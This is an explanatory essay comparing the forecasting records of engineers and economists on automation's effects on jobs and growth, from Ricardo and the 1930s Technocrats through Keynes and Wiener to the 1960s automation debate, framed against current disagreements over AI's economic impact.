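# The track records of technologists and economists in predicting the effects of automation

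## What the two groups forecast and how a forecast can be scored

People have been predicting how automation will affect jobs, wages and growth for about as long as the factory system has existed. Since the 1930s, engineers and economists have put many predictions on record with dates and numbers, and most of the older ones can now be checked against events.

The track records of economists and technologists matter now because the two groups disagree so widely about artificial intelligence, and how far to believe either depends partly on how well each kind of forecaster has done before. Forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth over a decade run from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), with most economists near the bottom of that range and many AI company leaders far above them. Lichtenberg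 (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reported that more than 200 economists and 16 Nobel laureates had called for urgent work on understanding AI's effects. Economists point to two centuries in which machines spread without lasting mass unemployment, while technologists reply that earlier machines could not think.

### Technologists and economists

Technologists, such as engineers, computer scientists, roboticists and heads of technology companies, forecast from knowledge of the machines. Economists forecast from economic theory, statistics or the history of earlier technologies. These definitions are based on method because job titles overlap. Herbert Simon won the Nobel prize in economics and also helped to found AI research. Peter McCrory is head of economics at Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had caused no material rise in US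 unemployment and that he expected none within a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had been warning of a jobs crisis since May 2025. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts the two views.

Surveys cannot easily sort people by method. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) recruited economists through their publications, conference talks and university departments, and AI industry professionals through their employers.

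Each group has dissenters. Among prominent academic economists, Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US productivity by 0.71% in total over ten years, while one of Anton Korinek's scenarios has the economy growing by 18% every year. Among the technologists, Ege Erdil is the lead author of a model from the research group Epoch AI that produces growth of 30% a year under its default settings. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) records that Erdil does not personally expect such growth in the United States within ten years.

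### Four links in a forecast

A forecast about automation usually combines several predictions, and it helps to separate them. The self-service till in a supermarket is an example.

1. **Capability:** what the machine can do. Can the till handle an ordinary basket of shopping as reliably and cheaply as a cashier?
2. **Adoption:** how fast the machine spreads through firms and households. How many shops install the tills, and by when?
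3. **Affected jobs:** what happens to the people who did the work. Do shops employ fewer cashiers, or move them to other duties, or pay them less?
4. **The whole economy:** what happens to total employment and to growth.

Karger and colleagues make a similar distinction. They say that economic forecasts about AI unavoidably combine a forecast of what the systems can do with a forecast of how the technology spreads. Their survey therefore gave respondents scenarios that described only capabilities, and warned them that regulation, social norms or integration problems could delay real use. A capability counted as achieved only if an AI system could match people on cost and reliability. That is a stricter test than a successful demonstration, and many disputes over whether a machine "can" do a job depend on which of the two tests is meant.

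A forecast can be right about what computers will be able to do and wrong about how that will affect jobs. The economist Kenneth Rogoff gives an example in Project Syndicate's *King Ludd is Still Dead* (2014). In the 1970s and 1980s, many people feared that chess professionals would become obsolete once computers played better than humans. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. But by Rogoff's account, far more people now make a living from chess than before, mostly by teaching children, even though second-tier players earn much less from tournaments than they did in the 1970s. The fear was right about capability, wrong about the number of jobs, and partly right about tournament players' incomes. Rogoff offers this as an anecdote, without employment data, so it is only weak evidence.

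The present dispute has the same structure. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They still consider growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, because several further conditions would all have to hold, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on what machines produce. Basic probability supports this kind of caution, since a forecaster who is 80% sure of each of four independent conditions should be only 41% sure that all four will hold.

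### The quantities that forecasters predict

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Growth in total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that increases in labour and capital do not explain. Suppose that in one year output grows by 3%, hours worked by 1% and the stock of machines and buildings by 3%. Labour productivity has then risen by about 2%. To find TFP growth, an economist multiplies the growth of each input by its share of national income, say two thirds for labour and one third for capital, and subtracts the results from output growth. This gives 3 − (⅔ × 1) − (⅓ × 3), or about 1.3%. Firms that buy more of the machines they already use can raise labour productivity with no gain in TFP, so a forecast about one measure cannot be scored with data on the other.

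Levels and growth rates are also easy to confuse. A technology that makes output 7% higher after ten years has added only about 0.7 percentage points to annual growth. Conversely, Moll and Imas point out that an economy growing at 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, so even single-digit growth forecasts are bolder than they look.

The unemployment rate, the familiar measure of employment, counts people without jobs only if they are looking for work. The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who either have a job or are looking for one. Suppose that out of 1,000 adults, 595 work and 25 are looking for work. Participation is 62% and unemployment is 4.0%. If machines displace 30 of the workers, about one in twenty, and all 30 give up looking for work, participation falls to 59% but unemployment rises only to 4.2%.

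Technological unemployment is unemployment that arises when labour-saving technology outruns the creation of other work. Küsters and Schneider (2025), in *What is Technological Unemployment?*, reviewed 153 articles in twelve leading economics journals and found that most definitions of the term were brief and imprecise. The *Oxford Dictionary of Economics* applies it to particular types of worker whose skills machines have made redundant, whether or not total unemployment rises. Other economists mean a rise in the overall rate. If machines eliminate one trade while total employment holds steady, a prediction of technological unemployment is true under the first definition and false under the second. Duration is also ambiguous, because few definitions specify how long a person must be out of work. Scoring by links removes at least the confusion of scale, because it places the end of a trade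 under affected jobs and technological unemployment, in the economy-wide sense, under the whole economy.

### Why higher productivity need not mean less work

Hours of work equal output divided by output per hour, or labour productivity. For small changes, hours therefore grow by roughly the growth of output minus the growth of productivity. If productivity rises by 3% in a year and customers want 3% more output, hours stay the same. If customers want only 1% more, hours fall by about 2% (1.01 ÷ 1.03 = 0.981), and ten such years would remove about 18% of the hours. Employers may cut hours by dismissing people or by shortening the working week, so jobs can fall by less than hours.

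Within one industry, much of the effect on employment depends on how buyers respond to a change in price. Suppose the 3% saving in labour lowers the price by 3%. If buyers purchase 3% more, employment holds; if they purchase only 1% more, it shrinks; if the lower price attracts many new customers, the industry hires. Economists call this responsiveness the elasticity of demand. An engineer cannot learn it by studying the machine, which is one reason an engineer can correctly predict what a machine will do and still misjudge its effect on employment.

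For the whole economy, demand means total spending, which can fall for reasons unconnected with machines. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth (2015) observe in *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* that worries about technology have often surfaced when growth was weak. After the 2007–2009 recession, many people blamed technology for unemployment that a shortage of demand may explain better. High unemployment therefore proves a forecast of technological unemployment right only if technology caused it.

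### How displaced work is replaced, and what that leaves open

Lower prices increase sales of the same good and also support work in other trades, because a household that pays less for cloth can spend the savings on something else. Higher profits and wages in the automated industry have a similar effect when people spend them. Technology also creates tasks around the machines, as when early 19th-century factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Mokyr and colleagues give even more weight to entirely new products and sectors. For example, the child of a displaced handloom weaver could become a telegraph operator. Economists of the time essentially missed this last source of work, so even those who correctly predicted that jobs would return had little idea what those jobs would be.

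The lump-of-labour fallacy is the belief that an economy contains a fixed quantity of work, so that each hour a machine takes over is permanently lost to people. It is a fallacy because the quantity of work depends on prices, incomes and the range of things on sale, all of which technology changes. The total can therefore grow, but it may not grow fast enough, and the new jobs may not go to the people who lost the old ones.

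Factories wiped out the workshops of English handloom weavers and frame knitters quite rapidly after 1815, and the real incomes of most domestic workers and independent artisans fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues find no large-scale technological unemployment in the period and describe the transition as largely a one-generation affair, but a generation is most of a working life. Wages in general also rose slowly, by less than 30% between the 1780s and the mid-1850s according to one estimate.

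The historical mechanisms worked because machines could do only a limited range of tasks and people did the rest. If machines could take on the new tasks too, people might stay employed only at much lower pay. In a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham summarises, full automation within 20 years leaves everyone employed but cuts wages by about 85%.

### Ricardo's change of mind

Economists have argued about the effects of automation from the start. David Ricardo, the leading British economist of the early 19th century, had long believed that machinery in any branch of production was a general good. In 1821 he withdrew that opinion in a chapter added to the third edition of *Principles of Political Economy*. He concluded that replacing labour with machinery is "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers".

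The reasoning rested on the wage-fund theory, in which employers pay wages out of a limited stock of capital. Suppose an employer has £1,000 and has always spent all of it on wages. If the employer spends £400 on a machine, £600 remains for wages, so the employer hires fewer people even though the machine is profitable. Ricardo thought this case was rather restrictive, and expected higher productivity to increase saving and the demand for labour in the long run.

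Thomas Mortimer wrote in 1772 that he wished never to see machines such as sawmills, which would shut out the labour of thousands. John Stuart Mill, by contrast, doubted in 1848 that improvements in production often hurt workers as a whole, even temporarily. By the late 19th century the "machinery question" had largely dropped out of mainstream economics, because living standards were plainly rising. The confident position people now associate with economists was therefore a later consensus. Ricardo's concession about the short run has held up better than Mill's doubt.

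### Rules for scoring, and their limits

A forecast can be scored if it has a named forecaster, a date, a quantity, a deadline and an outcome that someone has measured. Many famous statements lack one of these. Economists have traditionally predicted, in Rogoff's summary, that displaced people find other jobs, possibly after a long and painful adjustment. This prediction has a good record, but it sets no limit on how long the adjustment can take, so it could hardly have been proved wrong.

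Amodei's warning is easier to score. In May 2025 he told Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The quantities are clear and the window closes in May 2030, so the US unemployment rate of 4.2% in June 2026 does not refute it. Its weakness is the word "could", which gives no probability. Elon Musk's guess of September 2026 can be checked sooner. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026) quotes him as guessing that growth will rise from about 2% to about 4% in 2027.

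Bets force people to be exact. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, dismisses his own informal summary of the disagreement as "vague poetry" before setting out the literal terms. In an August 2026 wager, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a slump would not qualify. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have staked $60,000 on the fast-growth side, against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. At those odds, MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance of such a year is 20%.

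Anthropic published three scenarios, rather than a forecast, for the US economy in 2030. According to Euronews' *Anthropic says AI could bring both 15% growth and mass unemployment* (2026), they range from barely perceptible effects to growth of 15% a year with nearly a fifth of office workers out of a job. Almost any result would fit this range, so the scenarios can't be scored without a probability on each. A conditional forecast predicts an outcome assuming some other event happens, so it can be scored only if that event occurs. A model's output is its author's forecast only if the author believes it, and Erdil does not.

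Even strict scoring relies on a poor sample, because people remember forecasts that were spectacularly wrong or uncannily right and forget the dull ones that came roughly true. Selective quotation is also easier when a forecaster has made many predictions. Between May 2025 and June 2026, Amodei warned of mass job losses, then suggested that workers might become ten times as productive in the tasks left to them, then returned to the warning. A critic or an admirer could cite whichever statement suited them, so each statement needs to be dated and scored separately.

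A forecast can also turn out wrong because people acted on it. If a government reads a forecast of 10% unemployment, starts a large programme of public works and ends up with 5%, the forecaster may have been right about the danger. But any forecaster who was wrong can claim this, so it is credible only if someone can name the measure and show that it was big enough to account for the difference.

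There have been only a handful of waves of automation, each involving a different technology. If each of six waves had carried a 30% chance of mass unemployment, all six would still have passed without it about 12% of the time.

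## Machines and unemployment in the 1930s

In the winter of 1932–33, the lowest point of the Great Depression, at least a quarter of American workers had no job. A group of engineers in New York won national attention by arguing that machines had permanently eliminated much of the lost work, and that millions would stay idle even if production fully recovered. Most economists who studied the question replied that displaced workers would find other jobs in time. The economists' prediction came true in the 1940s, although the engineers' forecast fit the rest of the 1930s fairly well.

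### The Energy Survey of North America

The engineers called themselves Technocrats, and their spokesman was Howard Scott, a consulting engineer with little formal education. American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia* reports that a government investigation had accused Scott of waste and shoddy workmanship on a nitrates project during the First World War. Walter Rautenstrauch, professor of industrial engineering at Columbia University, nevertheless gave Scott a room there in about 1930 and told him to put the group's ideas on record.

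Two or three dozen unemployed architects, engineers and draftsmen then began an "Energy Survey of North America". They planned a chart for each of 3,000 commodities, showing the energy, workers and hours used to produce it since 1830. Time's *Science* pages reported in 1932 that the group had finished about 150 charts when it first sought publicity. Later that year, the magazine reported that charts of about 50 industries were ready for display.

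Scott's group tried to measure all economic activity in units of energy. They rated a human worker at one tenth of a horsepower, so a 300,000-horsepower turbine running all day did the work of 9 million men, with 3 million in each of three eight-hour shifts. The arithmetic is correct, but it has little bearing on jobs because employers had never hired 9 million men to do the turbine's work.

The figures on hours of labour per unit of output were more useful. By the Technocrats' count, a car took 1,291 man-hours to make in 1904 and 92 in 1929. They also reported that steelmakers used 600 million man-hours to produce 11 million tons in 1900, and 770 million to produce 58 million tons in 1929. The Technocrats gave the labour per ton as 70 hours in 1900 and 13 in 1929, although their totals imply about 55 hours for 1900. The same totals show that the industry used 28% more labour in 1929 than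 in 1900, even though each ton took far less, because output had grown more than fivefold.

They drew three conclusions that can be checked:

- If factories returned to their 1929 output, half of the 12 to 14 million unemployed would still have no work.
- Each worker needed to work only 660 hours a year to produce everything the country required.
- One new machine for making light bulbs replaced 10,000 men.

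The first conclusion comes from dividing 1929 output by a higher output per worker. But this calculation shows a lasting shortage of work only if output stays near its 1929 level, and the energy charts could not show whether it would.

### Errors in the engineers' figures

John H. Van Deventer, the editor of the trade journal *Iron Age*, found the survey full of mistakes. Scott had claimed that output per worker in the iron industry had risen 650-fold in fifty years, but the true figure was 23-fold. He had also credited flour workers with 30,000 barrels per person per day, when the true figure was 500. According to Simon Fraser University's *Denouement*, the American Engineering Council accused the Technocrats of using questionable data and drawing unwarranted conclusions. Columbia broke with Scott in January 1933, within days of a rambling speech broadcast nationwide on radio.

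Bowen (1933), in *Hanover Browsing*, compared the Technocrats' statements with a large government-sponsored survey of American social trends and other official data. Bowen found that the data supported the direction of the changes the Technocrats described, but thought that readers should discount many of the individual figures by half or more.

The Technocrats' figure of 10,000 men for the light-bulb machine was probably an estimate of how many people it would take to match the machine by hand, rather than a count of dismissed workers. Better data would not have solved this problem, because customers might never have bought so many bulbs at the price of handmade ones. The same probably applies to a figure that William Green, president of the American Federation of Labor, gave Congress in 1930. According to *Unemployment in the United States* (1930), the printed record of the hearings, he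 described a machine that made 73,000 bulbs in 24 hours, about 51 a minute, and put 992 men out of work. The Technocrats' machine made 540 a minute, roughly ten times as many, so their figure is in line with Green's. Time's second report lowered the speed to 442 a minute but left the 10,000 unchanged.

Jerome (1934), in *The Effects of Mechanization*, a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research, used "constructive displacement" to mean the number of extra workers that today's output would require under the old method. Actual displacement is the number of people who leave the crew when the machine arrives. Jerome collected 356 labour-saving changes from factories, mostly through visits in 1925. Together they reduced crews by 5,572 men, while constructive displacement was about 8,600. Nearly two thirds of the changes saved fewer than ten men each, and six large ones accounted for 29%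 of all the men saved. A forecaster who collected only striking examples would therefore have badly misjudged the typical factory.

The Technocrats also assumed that the best existing machines were already in general use or soon would be. They calculated that 4,000 men with the best equipment could have planted the whole American wheat crop of 1929. This was a forecast of what the machines could do, and adoption was much slower. Jerome describes a method of making tyre inner tubes that produced over four times as much per hour as the old one, yet spread very slowly because manufacturers did not want to scrap equipment they had already paid for.

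The figure of 660 hours a year has the same weakness. It comes to less than 13 hours a week, about a quarter of the factory working week in 1930. Even if people were content to live as they did in 1929, average output per hour would have had to quadruple, which takes 56 years at a growth rate of 2.5% a year. The claim was therefore about half a century early.

### What happened when output recovered

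The Technocrats' forecast about unemployment, 6 to 7 million people, did much better. American output regained its 1929 level in 1936. The economist Stanley Lebergott, whose estimates were long the standard series, put unemployment that year at about 17% of the labour force, or 9 million people. He counted people on government work-relief projects as unemployed. In 1976 the economist Michael Darby counted them as employed, which lowers the 1936 rate to about 10%, or somewhat more than 5 million people. The forecast lies between the two estimates.

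Part of this success was luck. The labour force had grown by about 4 million since 1929, which would have raised unemployment even if every old job had come back. But the engineers were right that employers would produce as much with fewer people. Output was no lower than in 1929, although employment was about 3 million lower.

Later research on productivity also partly supports the engineers. In *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003), the economist Alexander Field calculated that total factor productivity in the US private nonfarm economy grew by about 2.3% a year between 1929 and 1941, compared with about 2.0% in the 1920s. He found that industrial research expanded during the Depression, which many economists had thought of as a lost decade for technology, and that better roads helped make transport and distribution much more efficient. If output per hour grows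 by 2.3% a year for seven years while output stays flat, hours of work fall by about 15%.

That calculation also shows why unemployment could fall again. Output in the 1930s was low because spending was low, and the machines did not prevent it from rising. Once the government began to spend heavily on the war, output rose far above the 1929 level and unemployment fell to about 2% in 1943. The war years are an imperfect test, because the armed forces had by then taken about 9 million people. But civilian employment was also about 10 million higher than in 1936, and employers had kept their machines. The Technocrats had expected growing technological unemployment to make the price system itself collapse, which did not happen.

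Meredith Givens, one of the investigators of the time, had made a similar diagnosis before the war. According to Econlib's extracts from Amy Sue Bix's history of the debate, Givens attributed at most 10 to 15% of joblessness to mechanization and the rest to "idle machines rather than the busy machines", meaning that factories had stopped working. The estimate is rough, but it fits well with the rapid return of jobs once spending recovered.

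### Keynes on the next hundred years

John Maynard Keynes, the best-known economist of the period, largely shared the engineers' view of the machines. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he noted that American factory output per head rose by 40% between 1919 and 1925. He thought that people might within their own lifetimes do all the work of farming, mining and manufacturing with a quarter of the usual effort. He warned of "a new disease", technological unemployment, a term that had come into frequent use during the 1920s, according to Küsters and Schneider. Keynes called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" but did not say how long the phase would last, so this part of the forecast is hard to score.

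Keynes's long-range forecast was more exact. He predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years, which requires growth of between 1.4 and 2.1% a year. He reasoned that technical efficiency in Europe was already rising by more than 1% a year, and that capital compounding at 2% a year would multiply about sevenfold in a century.

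Keynes's 1930 forecast for incomes a century later has come true with a few years left to run. Output per person, after inflation, is now more than four times its 1930 level in Britain and more than seven times in the United States. The prediction was bold when he made it, during a slump. His broader claim, that the "economic problem" might be solved within the century, assumed no important wars and no important increase in population. Incomes reached the range he predicted even though the world then had its largest war and its population roughly quadrupled.

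Keynes's expectations about working hours were much less accurate. In the essay, he suggested that people would share out the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week. A fifteen-hour week with no holidays is 780 hours a year. In recent OECD figures, the average worker works about 1,800 hours a year in the United States, 1,500 in Britain and 1,340 in Germany, which has some of the shortest hours in the rich world. In Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren*, Kaushik Basu calls the prediction that technology would remove the need for work very inaccurate.

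Keynes's forecast was reasonable on the evidence of 1930. The working week in American manufacturing had fallen from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and Mokyr and colleagues note that the same rate of decline would have brought it to about 25 hours by 2015. At that rate, it would reach about 21 hours by 2030. Instead, the factory week has stayed close to 40 hours since the late 1940s. Annual hours per worker in the rich western economies roughly halved between 1870 and 1998, from about 2,950 to 1,500, but they would have to halve again to reach Keynes's figure.

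Economists have offered several explanations for why Keynes's forecast of short working hours was wrong. Keynes divided human needs into absolute ones, which people can satisfy, and relative ones, which come from the wish to be superior to others and may have no limit. He assumed that absolute needs would soon be met and that people would then prefer free time to more goods. Instead, people kept finding new things to buy, and many of these, such as modern medical care, have little to do with status. People also work for reasons other than income. The economist Edmund Phelps, whom Mokyr and colleagues quote, regards a challenging career as the main hope for self-realization.

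Higher wages can also discourage free time, because each hour off costs more in lost pay. Consistent with this, Americans who had not finished high school gained almost ten hours of leisure a week between 1965 and 2003, while college graduates gained less than one. The best-paid people, who could most easily afford a short week, now tend to work the longest hours. This counts against the idea that Keynes was wrong mainly because most people are still too poor to stop working. Employment among the less educated had also fallen, so some of the people who gained leisure may have wanted more work.

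People have also gained free time through longer schooling and retirement, which figures on hours per worker leave out. Even so, the Technocrats and Keynes made much the same mistake about hours. Both worked out how little labour it would take to meet present needs, and both expected demand to stop growing at some point. The forecasts in Keynes's essay have held up much better because he placed that point up to a century away, while the Technocrats thought they had already reached it.

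### The purchasing-power argument

In *The Problem of Unemployment* (1931), Paul Douglas and Aaron Director gave a detailed account of how displaced workers would find new jobs, which Keynes had not done. They adapted Say's law, the principle that producing goods creates the income with which people buy goods. They argued that when a machine saves customers or owners money, they spend it on other things, and that this spending creates jobs. Douglas and Director accepted that machines could cause temporary unemployment while spending and workers moved between industries, but denied that it could be permanent.

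Douglas had defended this reasoning before Congress in 1930 with an example about dock work, recorded in *Unemployment in the United States*. A port needs an average of 600 men a day, five days a week, at $6 a day, so it pays $18,000 a week in wages. If 1,000 men share the work, each earns $18. If 700 men do all of it, each earns about $26, and the other 300 must leave. Douglas argued that the 700 would together have about $5,600 more to spend each week, and their spending would create openings for the 300.

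Congressman Sumners reasonably kept asking what had become of the 300. The port still pays $18,000, and the extra money the 700 receive is, apart from rounding, the $5,400 that the 300 used to earn. Total spending therefore hasn't risen. A labour-saving machine raises the same difficulty, because customers gain what the displaced workers lose.

In *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, an economist's reply to the Technocrats, Dankert (1933) addressed this objection and granted it a little merit. Dankert answered that displaced workers keep spending for a while by using their savings and buying on credit, that producers hire in advance of sales, and that banks lend out the profits that owners deposit. These answers depend on business confidence. Dankert conceded that in 1933 the banks had plenty of money to lend but businesses did not want to borrow it, which comes close to admitting that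 the mechanism had temporarily stopped working.

Dankert correctly rejected the idea of a permanent shortage of jobs, but he also expected much shorter working days and a slump in the 1940s somewhat like the one under way when he wrote. The 1940s brought full employment instead.

The economist Hans Neisser made a more technical criticism in a 1942 article, which EconoSpeak's *The 'Technology' Trap* (2014) quotes at length. Bakvis (1973), in *"Permanent" Technological Unemployment Reconsidered*, sets out the two assumptions that Neisser thought the purchasing-power argument needed. The first is that other industries can expand without raising their prices, since any new spending absorbed by higher prices creates no jobs. The second is that each dollar of sales supports the same amount of employment in every industry. Suppose customers save $5,400 on goods that employ one worker for every $18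 of weekly sales, and spend it on goods that employ one for every $36. Then 300 jobs disappear and only 150 replace them.

Neisser concluded that economic theory could not rule out permanent technological unemployment. He also thought that the public vastly exaggerated its extent, and warned that the unemployment rate alone could neither prove nor disprove it. The recovery of the 1940s therefore refutes the Technocrats' forecast of ever-growing unemployment, but it does not show that Douglas and Director correctly explained why jobs return. Their mechanism had a decade to work, yet unemployment stayed high until the government spent on an enormous scale.

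According to Gregory Woirol, a historian of the debate, economists had come to agree by the late 1940s that no automatic mechanism guarantees new work for displaced workers (also quoted in EconoSpeak). They relied instead on government policy to maintain spending. By the early 1950s they were as confident as they had been in the late 1920s that machines would not cause lasting unemployment.

### Disagreement within each profession

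Not all engineers agreed with the Technocrats. Charles Kettering, head of research at General Motors, said engineers had spent fifty years trying to displace labour, so they would have failed if there were no unemployment. Robert Millikan, the physicist who led Caltech, suggested calling unemployment "leisure" and looking at its possibilities. But Dexter Kimball, dean of engineering at Cornell, believed that permanent technological unemployment already existed. IEEE-USA InSight collects these remarks, which are more opinions about the present than forecasts.

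Karl Compton, a physicist and the president of MIT, gave the clearest answer to the Technocrats from a scientist. In 1938 he wrote that for industry as a whole "technological unemployment is a myth", because new technology had created whole industries and had lowered prices enough to bring goods within reach of many more buyers. He accepted that it could be a serious problem for individuals in a town that had lost its mill or a trade that a new method had replaced. Almost a fifth of the labour force was out of work that year, counting people on relief projects. Compton's argument implied that technology would not cause lasting unemployment across industry as a whole, and that forecast had come true by 1943.

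Economists also disagreed with one another, although most rejected the idea of a permanent shortage of work. Ewan Clague, who later became US Commissioner of Labor Statistics, predicted in 1935 that machines would keep displacing workers faster than industry could reabsorb them, and that age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. His forecast had failed by 1943, when employers were competing for workers of every age. Edna Lonigan, an economist at the US Department of Labor, wrote in 1939 that unemployment had "little to do with machines" and blamed the price system for failing to create new jobs. Mokyr and colleagues cite both economists.

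A forecaster's method of reasoning was therefore a better guide to his opinion than his profession. Scott, an engineer, and Clague, an economist, both compared how fast machines were removing jobs with how fast existing industries were hiring. Compton, a physicist, asked how lower prices and new products would affect demand, as most economists did. Compton's approach gave better forecasts for the economy as a whole over ten years or more. From 1932 to 1936, however, the engineers' simple division of output by productivity was more accurate than the economists' general assurance that jobs would return.

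## The automation scare of 1949 to 1966

Soon after the Second World War, American scientists and social critics revived the fear of permanent technological unemployment that the Technocrats had spread in the 1930s. They now pointed to the electronic computer, which seemed able to take over routine decisions as well as physical work. The debate was most intense in the early 1960s, because unemployment had averaged more than 5% in every year since 1958, including years when output grew well. Most leading economists denied that computers were causing the unemployment, but they disagreed about what was.

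### Wiener's automatic factory

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at MIT, founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. On 13 August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the United Automobile Workers. A large corporation had asked Wiener for advice on automatic controls, and he had refused because he feared the effect on jobs. The letter, *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949), describes the machine he would have recommended. A small, cheap, fast computer would take readings from photoelectric cells and thermometers, work out a response, and turn shafts that drove the equipment. Sensors would report the shafts' positions back to the computer. Engineers could reprogram the same machine for different industries. Wiener expected it to lead to "the factory without employees", such as an automatic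 car assembly line.

In 1949, Norbert Wiener guessed that a critical situation would arise in ten to twenty years, between 1959 and 1969. He thought large-scale industrial unemployment might come within two years if a war forced industry to replace mobilised workers quickly. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared the automatic machine to slave labour and predicted unemployment that would make the Depression seem "a pleasant joke". The American Interest quotes this passage in its history of the debate.

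Wiener predicted the technology correctly but not when it would arrive. Engineers built control systems much like the one he described, but computers small and cheap enough for ordinary factories arrived only in the 1970s. The first industrial robot, the Unimate, started work in 1961 at a General Motors plant in New Jersey, where it picked up red-hot door handles. According to The American Interest, manufacturers were reluctant to buy such a costly and unproven machine while labour was plentiful. In January 1965 the journalist Charles Silberman wrote that no major American industry had a fully automated process. Car makers still rely largely on people for final assembly.

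The economic forecast was wrong. Between 1949 and 1969, annual unemployment in the United States peaked at 6.8%, in 1958, far below the levels of the Depression. The Korean War, which began ten months after the letter, partly tested the forecast about war. The mobilisation was much smaller than that of the Second World War, but employers met it mainly by hiring, and unemployment averaged 2.9% in 1953.

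*Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a forum essay, argues that Wiener overlooked the ways in which an economy adjusts, and illustrates one of them with a borrowed example. Suppose 30 units of labour make ten hot dogs, at two units each, and ten buns, at one unit each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units can make 15 hot dogs and 15 buns. Nobody has to lose work if customers want 50% more of each. One commenter replied that Wiener was imagining machines that could do any job an average person could do, for less than the minimum wage, and that such machines did not yet exist. On this reading, Wiener's forecast was conditional and remains untested. That is a fair defence of the passages in which he assumed that the revolution was complete, but not of his letter to Reuther, which gave a date.

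### The Triple Revolution memorandum

On 22 March 1964 the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about revolutions in weapons, human rights and "cybernation", its term for the combination of computers with self-regulating machines. Most of the text concerned cybernation. The 35 signers included the chemist Linus Pauling, the *Scientific American* publisher Gerard Piel and a few consultants on computers and automation. They also included the economists Gunnar Myrdal, Robert Heilbroner, Robert Theobald and Ben Seligman, although Myrdal noted he did not agree with everything. Most of the others were writers, academics and political activists, so the memorandum is a poor test of how well engineers forecast.

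The signers dated the first visible upsurge of cybernation to 1960, because output per hour had grown by more than 3.5% a year from 1961 to 1963. They expected that growth to speed up. But three years is a short period, and this one began in a recession. Output per hour usually rises quickly in a recovery, because firms can produce more with the staff they already have.

They pointed out that unemployment had been at or above 5.5% throughout the decade. They estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to keep the rate steady, and by another $40 to $60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level, and they thought this would become harder every year. They also believed that the official count of 4 million unemployed missed at least 4 million more, many of whom had given up looking for work and would probably never return. But labour force participation rose from 58.7%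 of adults in 1964 to 61.2% in 1975, because many more women took jobs. Men's participation fell from 81% to 78%. Longer schooling and earlier retirement explain part of that fall, and discouragement may explain some of it too.

The third claim was that a permanent jobless class was forming amid plenty. As evidence, the signers cited the 38 million Americans in poverty, almost a fifth of the population. But poverty and joblessness overlapped less than the signers implied, since about half of the poor lived in families whose main earner worked full time. The official poverty rate fell from 19% in 1964 to about 12% in 1975.

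Finally, the signers argued that private industry had almost stopped creating jobs. By their count, it had created only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962 "through its own efforts". They predicted that if computers spread through the service industries, as many experts expected, the private sector would not create a significant number of jobs in the coming years. These dates made the trend look worse than it was, because 1957 was near the top of a boom and the economy had not fully recovered by 1962.

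The committee's main proposal was to guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, whether or not anyone in it worked. The White House replied that Johnson had already asked Congress for a commission to study technology and the economy.

### Weak demand or mismatched workers

Economists had been arguing about the same unemployment since at least 1961. Time's *The Economy* described a clash that year between William McChesney Martin, chairman of the Federal Reserve, and President Kennedy's Council of Economic Advisers, headed by Walter Heller. Martin believed that much unemployment was "structural", meaning that technology and other changes had left people with the wrong skills or in the wrong places. He recommended retraining, and warned that a large stimulus to spending would cause inflation. The Council answered that structural unemployment mattered much less than unemployment from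 the recession.

Both conservatives and radicals supported the view that unemployment was structural. The sociologist Daniel Bell observed in The New York Review of Books in August 1965 that conservatives used it to oppose government deficits, while radicals such as Theobald and Seligman used it to argue that the economic system had to change.

Charles Killingsworth, an economist at Michigan State University, made the most careful case for a mismatch. He argued that the decline of farming and the growth of education, health care and research had "twisted" the demand for labour, so that employers wanted fewer people with little schooling and more with a lot. In his view, the workforce was adapting too slowly. His main evidence was that unemployment had risen among less-educated workers while falling among the better educated.

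Heller's side had two kinds of evidence against this. Edward Kalachek, working for a committee of Congress, used data from 1948 to 1957 to calculate how much unemployment to expect in each occupation and industry, given the national rate. Actual unemployment among blue-collar workers overall had risen less than the calculation suggested. Robert Solow, an MIT economist who had worked for the Council, found that regional differences in unemployment had not widened between 1950 and 1960, and that the shares of total unemployment in each occupation and industry had changed little. Both should have changed if machines were making the unskilled unemployable. Killingsworth (1979), in *Structural unemployment without quotation marks*, objected that Kalachek had tested a claim nobody made, that a sudden burst of structural change began in 1957 while demand was adequate. He also thought the broad occupational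 categories in the official data were nearly useless for this purpose.

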